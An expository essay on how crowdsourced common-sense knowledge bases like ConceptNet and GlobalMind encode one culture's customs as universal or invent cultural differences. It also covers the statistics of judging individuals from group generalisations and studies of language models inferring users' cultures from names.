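Chung gives the example of red arrows in stock-market reports, which mean falling prices in the United States and rising prices in Korea. An American who types "a red arrow means that a stock went down" has no reason to add "in America", because the sentence seems complete. In ConceptNet, the assertion would then apply to red arrows everywhere.

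People are bad at noticing when their own view is a local one. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) asked people about their concepts of animals and politicians, and how many others would give the same answer. Across most levels of real agreement, from almost none to about 80%, people guessed that around two thirds of the others would agree with them. The study covered concepts rather than customs, but a volunteer who overestimates agreement in the same way will see no need to say where a custom holds.

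The scores then favour whichever group is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the 14,000 contributors were American and 5% were Korean, and that one person in 500 in each group entered their group's version of the rule about arrows. The American version would get about 22 entries and the Korean version one or two, so one or two objectors could cancel out the Korean version.

A Korean who knows that the site's other users are mostly foreigners might write "in Korea" to avoid confusion. But the software would probably make that phrase part of a longer concept, as it did with "Some people in Australia". Even if no contributor was prejudiced, the plain concept would then have the American meaning, and the Korean one would be stored separately as a special case.

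It is not known how often common-sense knowledge bases present one culture's customs as universal. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier resources such as ConceptNet for treating culture-dependent knowledge as universal and reflecting their annotators' mostly Western backgrounds, but they did not test ConceptNet. Counting ConceptNet's statements about each nationality would not answer the question either, because the count would miss American customs that aren't labelled as American.

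### How far Americans agree with one another

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Whiting and Watts measured how widely people share everyday beliefs. They collected 4,407 English statements, including 581 from ConceptNet and 697 from ATOMIC, a later crowdsourced collection about the causes and effects of everyday events. The rest came from news stories, campaign e-mails, books of aphorisms and people who wrote statements on request. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 2,046 workers each saw 50 statements chosen at random and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each statement.

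In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) score a statement's "commonsensicality" by combining consensus and awareness. If *p* is the share of people who agree with the statement, consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness, *a*, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. Commonsensicality is √(*c* × *a*), so a statement scores high only if both are high.

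One of their statements is an occupational stereotype, in the neutral sense of the word: "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic." Of those who rated it, 89% agreed and 100% thought that most others would. Its consensus is therefore 0.78, its awareness 1, and its score about 0.88. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14. Even the people who did not agree with the accountant statement expected most others to agree. Someone like that might still have typed it into OMCS as common knowledge.

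CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from Whiting and Watts's laboratory, reports that people agreed most about plain factual statements on the physical world, and that race and political leaning made little difference to what they considered common sense. Ruomeng Liu's reading-group slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, add that statements about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than those about social science, philosophy and religion. Statements about what groups of people are like belong mostly to the social subjects, where agreement was lower.

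Whiting and Watts also looked at how many people share a whole set of beliefs. In a sample of 50 statements, only about 8% of people had the same beliefs about a quarter of them, and almost nobody had the same beliefs about half. Whiting concluded in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Is Common Sense?* that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

That conclusion depends on a strict test, in which two people matched on a statement only if they gave the same opinion and also made the same prediction about others. It also depends on a statistical model, because real ratings covered only about 1% of the possible pairs of person and statement and the model supplied the rest. Whiting and Watts found that the model tended to overestimate agreement, so using it doesn't necessarily make the result too pessimistic.

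Nguyen and colleagues later divided the raters at random into two halves and computed every statement's score separately in each. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. They take this as evidence of how much people differ, but much of the gap must come from the small number of raters, about a dozen per statement in each half, because random halves of one population should not differ systematically. The result is still a problem for ConceptNet, where many assertions have a single supporter, because one person gives almost no measure of what a population takes for granted if even a dozen give an unstable one.

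The raters were English-speaking residents of the United States, and according to the 2025 preprint of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, all but ten were from there. The finding that demographic differences hardly matter therefore can't be extended to differences between countries.

### Weddings and funerals in the United States and India

Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, compared how Americans and Indians described six rituals that most societies have in some form: birth, coming of age, weddings, funerals, New Year and birthdays. Respondents said where and when each event takes place, how long it lasts, how many people come and who matters most, then answered questions about what those people do and feel. The researchers received 77 responses, 39 from Americans and 38 from Indians, with at least five per ritual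 from each country.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a wedding | A few hours | Several days |
| Wedding guests | Under 100 | Several hundred |
| Third most important person at a wedding | Bride's mother | Groom's mother |
| Length of a funeral | A few hours | 13 days |
| Most important people at a birth, in order | Mother, father, doctor | Father, mother, family |

A statement that weddings last an afternoon, with no country label, would be wrong for most of the Indian respondents. The funeral figures may differ partly because respondents understood the word differently. Many Hindu families observe about 13 days of rites after a death, while Americans probably had only the service in mind. But a program would also need this information to interpret "funeral" in an Indian text.

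Acharya and colleagues say their sample is too small for quantitative conclusions. It also overrepresented Tamil speakers. Seventeen respondents named Tamil as their native language and only seven named Hindi, which has several times as many native speakers in India. Some of the answers recorded as Indian may therefore be specific to Tamil speakers. In an appendix on ethics, they agree that work like theirs could reinforce existing stereotypes and say the problem needs careful thought.

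### Differences within India

Madhusudan and colleagues tested whether "Indian" is a useful label for common sense. They recruited five people from each of five regions of India and asked all 25 people 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent replies. At least one region had an answer for 515 questions, and all five had one for 132. The answer was the same in all five regions for 52 of those 132 questions (39.4%).

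The usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West. Respondents in most regions said shops offer discounts most often around Diwali, but those in the East said Durga Puja. Agreement was highest on traffic and lowest on festivals.

Chance alone could explain why so few questions had an answer in every region. If 80% of people all over India held the same view, a group of five would reach the four-person threshold about 74% of the time, and all five groups would do so only about 22% of the time. Chance does not so easily explain why the regions gave different answers to 80 of the 132 questions on which each had reached agreement. But some of those differences are small. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, and did the same with bangles and jewellery. They also chose questions about cultural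 practices, so the 39.4% does not apply to common sense in general, much of which concerns physical facts such as dew being wet. The participants were English speakers recruited online, so the study could not show how far rural Indians or those who speak no English would have agreed with them.

To measure which region's answers language models give by default, the researchers in the same study asked eight models 79 multiple-choice questions about India without naming a region. Each option was the usual answer in one or more regions. All eight models chose Central Indian answers 25% to 46% more often than chance would predict, and also favoured the North. Madhusudan and colleagues suspect that this is because Hindi dominates Indian-language text on the web, but they did not test that explanation.

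## Programs that infer differences between cultures

In 2006, two projects with ties to the MIT Media Lab used common-sense knowledge bases to automatically infer cultural differences between nations. Their developers wanted to warn people of misunderstandings and help software suit its users. Anacleto and de Carvalho explain that designers often overlook the cultural assumptions in their own products, and that nobody can test a product by hand for every culture that might use it.

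Chung illustrates the aim with a story about a Korean businessman in an American restaurant. He walks past the hostess, takes a free table by the window, calls out to the nearest waiter when he is ready to order, and pays the exact bill. Chung writes that all of this would be fine in Korea. In a second version, he learns from his phone that he should wait for the hostess, order from his own waiter and leave a tip of about 15%. A guidebook could give the same advice, but someone has to write one for each pair of countries. The researchers hoped a program could find the differences by comparing what people in each country had typed.

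### An e-mail about dinner

One of the two systems is an e-mail program that monitors what the user types and comments on possible misunderstandings. *Can Common Sense uncover cultural differences in computer applications?* (Anacleto, Lieberman and colleagues, 2006) describes a prototype limited to eating habits in Brazil, Mexico and the United States. The prototype used a network of assertions for each country and a larger general network built from the English OMCS. For Brazil, the team selected a small group of sentences about food and translated them freely into English. The Mexican sentences were already in English, and the team does not explain who wrote them.

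In the team's example, the user writes to a colleague in Brazil, "I am going to have a dinner next Friday in my place." A language parser reduces this to a verb, a subject and two objects: "have", "I", "dinner" and "my place". The day of the week drops out. The assistant then looks up the objects in the general English network to find related concepts, which include lunch, food, meal and salad, and uses these to retrieve assertions from the national networks. For Mexico and the United States, it finds these among others:

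| Subject | Mexican network | American network |
|---|---|---|
| Time of dinner | Between 8 and 9 p.m. | Between 6 and 7 p.m. |
| Kind of meal | Light | Heavy |
| A dessert | Rice with milk | Pumpkin pie |
| A food | Chocolate | Chocolate |

Next, the assistant compares the wording of the assertions across countries and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. It also looks for analogies. If assertions from two countries have the same relation and one concept in common, the assistant treats the concepts that differ as counterparts. For example, if dinner is a heavy meal in the Brazilian network and lunch is one in the Mexican network, the assistant would match dinner in Brazil with lunch in Mexico. The team's screenshot includes the line "Dinner is for Brazilians what lunch is for Mexicans".

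Many assertions have no useful counterpart. The team notes, for example, that coffee and cookies in Mexico and baked chicken in the United States are both answers to what dinner is but do not correspond in any interesting way. The assistant ranks these unmatched assertions by relevance and similarity and displays the top ones, using a fixed English template for each relation. The user therefore reads that "Mexicans think that dinner is coffee and cookies", that Brazilians think it is soup, and that Americans think it is steak and eggs.

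### How one person's supper becomes a national belief

A single contributor could produce the line about cookies. Someone might type that dinner is coffee and cookies, perhaps thinking of the night before. The software would store (dinner, IsA, coffee and cookies) in the network labelled Mexico. The assistant would retrieve it because the invitation mentions dinner, and the template would put "Mexicans think that" before the statement. The ranking, as Anacleto and colleagues describe it, does not depend on how many people entered a sentence.

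The template adds a nationality and a belief that the contributor never mentioned. It also produces a generic statement, which readers tend to apply to nearly every member of a group. The user sees no number that would discourage this interpretation.

The line is probably partly true. According to the same data, Mexicans have lunch between 2 and 4 p.m. and a light dinner after 8, so coffee and cookies is a believable supper. But the American network uses "dinner" for a heavy meal. A useful warning would be that a Mexican guest may expect a late, light meal, without assuming that this particular guest does. The assistant had that information. Its screen shows the hour, but it gives examples such as quesadillas and cookies instead of the general point that the meal is light.

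Anacleto and colleagues do not claim to have fully described any national culture. They call the answers plausible rather than completely accurate, since members of the public can disagree about what people eat. They also admit that the general English network, which they used as the "standard" for comparison, has its own cultural bias. In the dinner example, that network supplied the related concepts, so a Brazilian custom that English-speaking contributors did not connect with dinner would have been less likely to come up.

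Their proposed remedy is a worldwide knowledge base without culturally specific statements. But building it would require knowing which statements are culturally specific, which the comparison was supposed to reveal.

The team had not yet run formal user tests. Informal feedback suggested that the assistant was not very accurate, but that users appreciated an occasional good suggestion and did not find the rest too distracting. Lieberman and colleagues had made this "fail-soft" argument for common sense in general. It works for photographs, because users can see whether a suggested picture fits. A user who needs advice about Mexico is less able to judge it, since someone who could recognise the line about cookies as a poor summary of Mexican dinners would have little need for the assistant.

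*Finding Cultural Differences in Text*, a short project description from the MIT Media Lab, applies the same idea to a party invitation. The system could infer that guests might expect hip-hop dancing in an American context, while salsa might be the norm in a Mexican one. The description gives no evidence for either expectation. Salsa developed largely among Puerto Rican and Cuban musicians in New York, and hip-hop dancing would surprise the guests at many American parties. A host could probably predict the dancing better from the type of party and the guests' ages than from the country.

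### GlobalMind's search for equivalents

Chung thought the e-mail assistant was limited because people had entered the cultural differences by hand. GlobalMind was meant to compute them for any two countries, and it had one module for similarities and another for differences.

The Similar-concept Inference Module looks for the nearest equivalent of a concept in another culture, which may not be its dictionary translation. An American fork, for example, has the same role at the table as Korean chopsticks. The module starts from "fork" in the English network and collects everything within three links of it. Bilingual volunteers had translated some of the collected assertions, and the module follows these translations into the Korean network, where it again collects everything within three links. It then scores each Korean concept by how closely its connections resemble those of "fork".

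Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. Links to concepts with very many links have lower weights, because a link to "person" is less informative than a link to "heat". The module multiplies the weights along a longer route, so distant connections count for less. In Chung's illustration, links of 0.63 and 0.42 make a route of 0.2646. The module displays the two Korean concepts with the highest scores. For "fork", these were the Korean words for fork and chopsticks, in that order.

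Chung tested this module on 72 common English nouns, and it found a Korean match for 61. Seven Koreans judged the results. They rated the top candidate the same as the English word in 76.5% of their answers and similar in another 9.2%. They rated the second candidate the same or similar in only 46.9%.

Chung compared these results with a chance rate of 50%, because two of the four possible answers counted as a match. That rate is right for judges who answer at random, but a Korean word picked at random would almost never match, so both candidates did much better than chance. Comparing the module with a bilingual dictionary would have been a harder test. The dictionary already contained 49 of the 61 top candidates. For the other 12, where the module might have improved on the dictionary, judges answered 71% of the time that the words did not match. For "Indian", the module offered the Korean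 word for Asia.

Chung found that in most of the failures the Korean network did not contain the right word, so the module returned the best available alternative. Gaps in the data caused more problems in the module for differences.

### Subtracting one country from another

Chung's Differences Inference Module finds what distinguishes two cultures by comparing their knowledge bases and removing what they share. The user enters a situation, such as "restaurant". The module collects the American assertions linked to that concept, uses Google's translator to find the Korean word, and collects the Korean assertions linked to that word. It follows only one link because Chung found that following two brought in too much irrelevant material. It then translates the Korean assertions into English, deletes the American assertions that have a match, and reports the rest as cultural differences.

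Machine translation was poor in 2006, so Chung could not require the wording to match exactly. The module treats two assertions as the same if they have the same relation in the same direction and share at least one word stem on each side. One Korean assertion was that people wear a wedding dress at a wedding. The translator rendered the second half as "the [wey] [ting] puts on the dress", but "wedding" and "dress" were enough to match it with the American version.

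To see what happens when a fact is missing, suppose the Korean network's only fact about restaurants is that they employ waiters.

| American assertion | In the Korean network? | True in Korea? | What the module does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants employ waiters | Yes | Yes | Deletes it, correctly |
| Restaurants serve food | No | Yes | Reports a difference, wrongly |
| Customers tip the waiter | No | No | Reports a difference, correctly |

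Korean restaurants serve food, but no Korean contributor had entered that fact. The module cannot distinguish this missing entry from a real cultural difference such as tipping, because in both cases it finds an American assertion and no Korean one.

In database research, the closed-world assumption treats a statement missing from a collection as false, which works for a complete list such as a railway timetable. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) recommends the open-world assumption for knowledge bases because none of them can be complete. Even one with 500 Bob Dylan songs should answer "maybe" when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. *UnCommonSense* (2022) notes that Ascent, a large knowledge base extracted from the web, lacked the assertion that elephants have eyes. GlobalMind's subtraction in effect treats the Korean network as complete.

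People make the same mistake when they read such data themselves. Anacleto's *Recognizing Cultural Differences on Food* compares what contributors in Brazil, Mexico and the United States associated with parties. The Brazilian entries include savoury snacks, sweets, cake, barbecued meat and beer. The Mexican entries are beer and tequila, and the American entries are beer and vodka. It concludes that Mexicans and North Americans "are happy in a party with drinks only", although the same table lists a birthday cake with candles for all three countries.

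The American entries for Christmas are cranberry sauce, pineapple salad and frozen Christmas pudding, and Anacleto infers from them that Americans have a taste for sweet dishes. Americans usually eat cranberry sauce with turkey, but turkey is missing from the entries, evidently because too few contributors had added it.

### GlobalMind's test on restaurants and funerals

Chung tested the differences module on English sentences about restaurants and funerals. The judges were five Koreans who had each lived in Korea for at least 20 years and five Americans who had never lived abroad. They marked whether each sentence was common sense in their own country. A sentence counted as a real difference if the Americans accepted it and the Koreans rejected it.

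The module had sorted 63 sentences. Chung set aside six that too few of the Americans accepted, which left 57.

| | All sentences | Returned as differences | Deleted as shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentences | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Common sense in both countries | 51 (89.5%) | 32 (86.5%) | 19 (95.0%) |
| Real differences | 6 (10.5%) | 5 (13.5%) | 1 (5.0%) |

Of the 37 sentences that the module returned as cultural differences, 32 were common sense in both countries. The list includes "restaurants can serve food", "a restaurant is for eating" and "funerals are sad". The Korean businessman might conclude from it that Americans are unusual in finding funerals sad, while somebody who already knew both countries could pick out the advice to tip the waiter as a real difference.

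The subtraction raised the rate of real differences only from 10.5% to 13.5%. Chung reported a p-value of 0.174, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and wrote that the result "weakly supports" the module. A program that deleted 20 of the 57 sentences at random would do at least as well as GlobalMind about 30% of the time, removing no more than one of the six real differences.

Several details weaken the result further. "At the resturant, tip the waiter" [sic] appears twice in the list of differences, so this one custom probably accounts for two of the five successes. "Waiters can serve food in a restaurant" is listed both as a difference and as shared, probably because the module searched for restaurants and waiters separately. None of the deleted sentences got an answer from all five Koreans, and those about funerals got only three answers each. The Koreans split two against two on two of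 the deleted sentences that Chung counted as shared. Counting those as differences would raise the number of real differences wrongly deleted from one to three.

The module also deleted "going to a restaurant is for the rich" because it classified the statement as common sense in both countries, although only one judge in each country accepted it. The test covered only sentences from the English network, so it did not measure whether the module was any better at describing Korea to Americans.

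### Would more data have helped?

Chung did not regard the 86.5% as a failure of the method, because the Korean network was small and the module would find more matches and delete more of the shared sentences as the network grew. Chung presented the test as a check on the module's potential and gave more importance to wrong deletions, because a real difference that the module deletes is lost permanently.

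More data would certainly remove some of the false differences. If a Korean types that restaurants serve food, that sentence leaves the list. The test figures also make it possible to estimate how much data the module would need. Let *d* be the number of real differences among the American sentences, *s* the number of shared ones, and *c* the proportion of the shared ones that the module finds and deletes. If it never deletes a real difference, the share of its output that is correct is

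*d* / (*d* + *s*(1 − *c*)).

In the test, *d* was 6 and *s* was 51, and the module deleted 19 of the 51, so *c* was about 37%. For half of the output to be correct, *c* would have to reach 88%, and for nine tenths, nearly 99%. These thresholds are high because the two countries have far more similarities than differences, at least in the sort of sentence that people type into these sites.

The OMCS collection that Chung reused had over 700,000 English sentences, about 46 times as many as GlobalMind had collected in Korean. With such a gap, the "differences" mostly reflect which collection is bigger. Adding sentences in both languages would not necessarily close the gap, because new English sentences also need Korean matches, and later contributions tend to cover less obvious things, such as delis, the subject of one sentence already on the list of differences.

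Wrong deletions would become more common as the data grew. The module matches assertions that share only one word on each side, so every new Korean sentence adds another chance of a false match. For a country where people wear white at funerals, the assertion (funeral, OnEvent, wear white clothes) would match the American (funeral, OnEvent, wear black clothes), and the module would delete the American assertion as common to both cultures. The same would happen with the red arrows in stock-market reports, which have opposite meanings in the United States and Korea. If a Korean entered that customers do not tip the waiter, the module could match that with the American sentence about tipping and delete the difference the businessman needed to know.

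The one real difference that GlobalMind wrongly deleted was about dressing nicely for a funeral, which all five Americans accepted and all three Koreans who answered rejected. GlobalMind probably deleted it because it matched some Korean sentence about clothes and funerals. Comparing meanings more strictly would prevent many such errors, and software can now do this much better. Better matching and more data would not help with sentences filed under the wrong country, as some of the old OMCS sentences probably were.

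The simplest way to learn whether a statement missing from a knowledge base is false is to ask someone. Acharya and colleagues asked Americans and Indians the same questions about weddings and funerals. If a respondent says that a wedding lasts several days, that contradicts the American answer, whereas the absence of any statement about the length of weddings in a knowledge base does not. This approach can find only the differences that the researchers' questions cover.

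GlobalMind nearly did something similar. It asked bilingual users to translate a sentence only if it was common sense for them, and by June 2006 they had linked 5,556 pairs of English and Korean sentences. A Korean who translated "restaurants serve food" had more or less confirmed that this was true in Korea. But Chung did not count translations as original Korean common sense, and the module looked for an original Korean sentence that resembled the translation before it deleted anything.

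Developers can now ask a language model directly how societies differ. The models seem to understate the differences, whereas GlobalMind reported too many. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey answers on 150 scenarios. After a correction for sampling noise in the survey, the models' estimates varied between societies only 47% to 54% as much as people's answers did.

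### Culturally adapted translation

In Brazil, researchers used the same kind of knowledge to improve translation. *Using Common Sense to generate culturally contextualized Machine Translation* (Caseli, Sugiyama and Anacleto, 2010) gives the example "Jump, you chicken!" The Portuguese word for the bird is "galinha", but as slang it means a man with many girlfriends, so a literal translation would lose the accusation of cowardice.

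Caseli and colleagues planned a bilingual chat that combined a statistical translator with the English and Brazilian ConceptNets. They had trained the translator on 17,397 pairs of sentences from a science magazine, a poor source of slang. If an American wrote about borrowing a "C-note", the translator might leave the word untranslated. The chat would look it up in the common-sense network and show the American that it means 100 dollars, and the American could rewrite the message using words in the translator's vocabulary. They also considered adding such knowledge before or during translation, but in 2010 they were working on corrections afterwards.

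*C2C* (Sugiyama, 2011) describes the finished chat and a pilot study with Brazilian and Canadian users. The pilot found evidence that the chat helped them communicate, along with things to improve, but it could not show how large the benefit was. The design avoids GlobalMind's main error. If nobody has entered a definition of "C-note", the user gets no help with the word, but the program draws no conclusion about Brazilians or Americans. The sender also sees the definition before the message goes out and can usually tell whether it is right, since it explains the sender's own slang.

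Besides using different slang, people differ in how directly they refuse or disagree. A literal translation can make a phrase look like agreement when the writer did not agree, and a team may miss a deadline as a result. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examines whether language models translating between English and Japanese adjust formality, directness and softening phrases to the reader's culture, and which instructions make them do it better.

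## From a statement about a culture to a judgement about a person

A program that adapts a message to its reader's culture has to assume something about one particular reader. An assistant like the one that commented on dinner invitations might reason like this about a guest:

1. Mexicans eat a light dinner.
2. That statement is reliable.
3. The guest is Mexican.
4. The assistant has no better information about the guest.
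5. So the assistant should treat the guest as someone who eats a light dinner.

A judgement about a person doesn't follow from a statement about their culture, even if the statement is true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, but a duck chosen at random will probably never lay an egg, because drakes never do and some females die too young. To judge how likely a member of a group is to have a trait, we need to know what proportion of the group has it, and a generic statement like "Ducks lay eggs" doesn't give that proportion.

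### What a reliable statement leaves out

A statement about a group can mislead even when the proportion behind it is known. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) gives an example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. If 60% of Swedes are honest, and so are 60% of all humans, saying that Swedes are honest is misleading because listeners will think Swedes are more honest than other people.

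A trait can also set a group apart without being common in it. Suppose 10% of people in one country have red hair, against 1% elsewhere. Red hair is then distinctive of the country, even though 90% of its people don't have it. *Stereotypes*, by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, models people as giving too much weight to traits that are more common in a group than in a comparison group. The resulting beliefs start from real differences, but they are most distorted when the groups are similar. Because GlobalMind reports only differences, it would encourage this mistake even if its data were perfect.

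### Variation within a country

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among group averages also holds among individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the standard example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less literate than other residents. They had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

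Research on national values runs the same risk. Geert Hofstede, whose employee surveys popularised scoring countries on traits such as individualism, found four dimensions by comparing countries. He found no matching dimensions among individuals, as Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues point out in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* Countries where many people value free time may also be those where many value challenging work, even if, within each country, the people who value free time are no keener on challenging work than anyone else. A high national score for individualism therefore doesn't show that the country is full of "individualists".

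A simpler mistake is to assume that every member of a group matches the group's average. This matters more when members differ more, and their values differ a great deal. Estimates from pooled studies place 80% to 90% of the variation in cultural values within countries rather than between them. The same research suggests that profession and social class may distinguish cultures better than nationality does.

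Suppose that 20% of the variance in some value lies between countries. Guessing the world average for everybody gives a typical error of one standard deviation. Guessing each person's national average reduces that to √0.8, or about 0.89, standard deviations, so knowing the country removes only about 11% of the error.

We can also compare two quite different countries, one whose average is a standard deviation above the mean of all countries and one whose average is a standard deviation below it. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the lower-scoring country will still outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about 24% of the time.

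Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three surveys, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines what individuals value. Greenfield (2013) replied that this pattern may be recent. Cities, schools and the Internet have made countries more alike and, on Greenfield's theory, people within each country more different, so the same surveys might have given another result decades earlier.

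This does not apply to every custom. Which side of the road people drive on varies almost entirely between countries, so a program can reliably infer the side from the country. For the length of a wedding, the share of variation that lies between countries is probably smaller than for driving but larger than for values.

### How people judge a stranger

People who read a generalisation may apply it to a stranger without help from software. Hammond and Cimpian studied how they do this in *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes* (2017), and Cimpian's slides, *Generics and Stereotypes*, give the details.

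The first of four studies began with 45 stereotypes from research papers and kept the 27 that a panel of 65 people thought others believed. Another 97 people then answered three kinds of question about each stereotype. They rated their agreement with a generic statement, such as "African Americans are athletic", estimated what percentage of the group had the trait, and judged whether an unfamiliar individual had it: "Suppose that Person Y is African American. Is Person Y athletic?"

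The researchers then calculated how strongly each kind of belief predicted the judgement while holding the other constant. A coefficient of 0.51 means that when agreement with the generic statement was one standard deviation higher, the judgement was 0.51 standard deviations higher.

| What people judged | Participants | Generic belief | Percentage estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether a stranger has the trait | 97 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
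| The same, with 30 new stereotypes | 185 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| The same 30 stereotypes again | 98 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Whether an unfamiliar animal or object has a trait | 96 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Whether a person's trait is due to biology | 177 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Generic beliefs predicted judgements of people better than estimates did in every study. In the first study, part of this advantage may have come from the answer format, because people gave their generic beliefs and judgements on the same seven-point scale but their estimates on a slider. The second study used sliders for both kinds of belief, and the gap narrowed from 0.20 to 0.13.

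The result for animals and objects is harder to explain. The 30 items came from the study by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg, in which generic beliefs had predicted better than estimates, but here they predicted much worse. Cimpian speculates that generic beliefs may have a special role in judging people, perhaps because social traits are more ambiguous.

The studies are also correlational, since nobody changed what the participants believed. Percentage estimates also mattered, especially to people who think more analytically. An assistant that showed a percentage beside each generalisation might therefore encourage more careful judgements, although the studies didn't test that.

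### Guessing who belongs to a culture

A chatbot seldom has information about a user's culture, but it often has their name. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories.

Pawar and colleagues tested how a user's name affects language models' answers. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries and put each one in a prompt beginning "My name is", followed by general questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether the main suggestion in each answer favoured the country the name came from. It agreed with human annotators on 91% of a test set. They then subtracted the rate at which answers favoured that country when the prompt contained no name.

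Names had a modest effect on average. The share of answers that favoured the name's country rose from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The effect was much larger for some countries, including Japan, Korea and India, where it reached 20% to 35%. A user with a Korean name might therefore get Korean suggestions fairly often, while most users with Irish or Brazilian names would notice no difference.

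Some of the names are used in several countries. For "Jun", 19.5% of answers contained Japanese suggestions, 10.1% Chinese ones and 2.8% Filipino ones, so a Filipino called Jun is far more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening. They also measured it by asking models to list the countries a name might come from and then choose one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models listed Canada but chose another country, usually the United States.

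Choosing the more populous country is often reasonable when a program has to guess. There are far more Americans than Canadians named James, so the program should choose the United States. But this rule gives the wrong answer for every Canadian James, and more generally for the smaller group whenever two groups share a name. Population also doesn't explain all the models' choices. They assigned 16 Mexican names to Spain, which has far fewer people than Mexico.

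Other clues can be much more informative. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations in which users from ten countries mentioned details such as a national shop chain or a telephone number in the local format. The best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue, and almost always from two. But the clues were chosen to point to one country, and a clue about where someone lives doesn't show where they grew up. For example, a Moroccan student in Paris may well buy a thermometer from Fnac, the French chain in one of the paper's conversations.

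The models often failed to use what they had inferred. When asked about a temperature or a distance, they frequently gave the wrong units for the user's country unless prompted to work out the user's background first. Miao and colleagues chose units because they are fairly safe to adapt. A country standardises its units, so the Moroccan student needs Celsius in Paris regardless of background.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects of names in the United States. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled the user's race and gender in different ways. Names typical of Black and White Americans led to almost the same answers. Dialect and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male" sometimes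 changed the answers, but not always in the same direction.

The two studies of names don't contradict each other. One asked questions such as what to wear to a party, which leave room for a cultural suggestion. Tonneau and colleagues asked for a yes, a no or a salary, and chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. Their results give good reason not to assume that a model that suggests kimchi to a user with a Korean name will also give them worse legal advice.

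In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues call inferring a person's identity from a name "simply unacceptable" on methodological and ethical grounds, though they accept research into how people perceive names. The case against relying on a name is strong for migrants, their children and anyone with a name from one culture and an upbringing in another. It is weaker when a system only makes a tentative suggestion that the user can see and reject.

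### How the errors combine

Variation within the group and mistakes about membership both make a prediction less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a group, G, have some trait and 30% of other people have it. When the program labels someone a member of G, it is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 people with that label:

| | Have the trait | Lack it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members of G | 48 | 32 | 80 |
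| Other people | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Everyone labelled G | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The probability that a labelled person has the trait is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

If the program states the trait as a fact about each of these people, it will be wrong 46% of the time. Knowing for certain who belongs to G would reduce that only to 40%, because most of the errors are about real members of G who lack the trait.

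The 80% in this example is the share of labels that are correct. A developer might use the same figure to mean that the program recognises 80% of G's members and correctly excludes 80% of everyone else. If G made up a tenth of the users, the program would label 8 members and 18 non-members as members of G out of every 100 users. About 31% of its labels would be right, and the probability of the trait would fall to 0.39.

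The calculation also assumes that the people the program recognises are typical of their group. But a family that chooses a traditional name may also keep traditional customs, which would raise the probability, while people who have emigrated may have dropped some of those customs.

Whether 0.54 is high enough depends on how much harm a wrong guess does compared with the good a right one does. On average, acting on the guess is worthwhile if a wrong guess does less than 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does ten times as much, the probability has to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The program in the example could not reach 0.91 for any trait that 30% of outsiders share, because even if every member of G had the trait, the probability that a labelled person had it would be only 0.86.

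### When better information is available

Group statistics are most useful when a program has no other information about someone, which is seldom the case for long. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* discusses an experiment about the professions of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth. Before learning any facts about them, participants could go by how common each profession is among men and women, or treat the two alike for fairness. Once participants knew the professions, neither approach was relevant. Similarly, the Mexican average is irrelevant once a guest has said "I eat a big dinner".

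Giving a model a demographic profile is a poor substitute for such facts. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict the answers of 1,000 respondents to the long-running international World Values Survey on 55 questions. Five of the models did better with a profile that gave age, education, occupation, continent and similar details than without one. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with a person's real answers rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

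Zhong and colleagues argue that the models achieve such gains by stereotyping. For 81% of the people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their own answers were. When the researchers compared people with other real members of the same group, the figure was about 50%.

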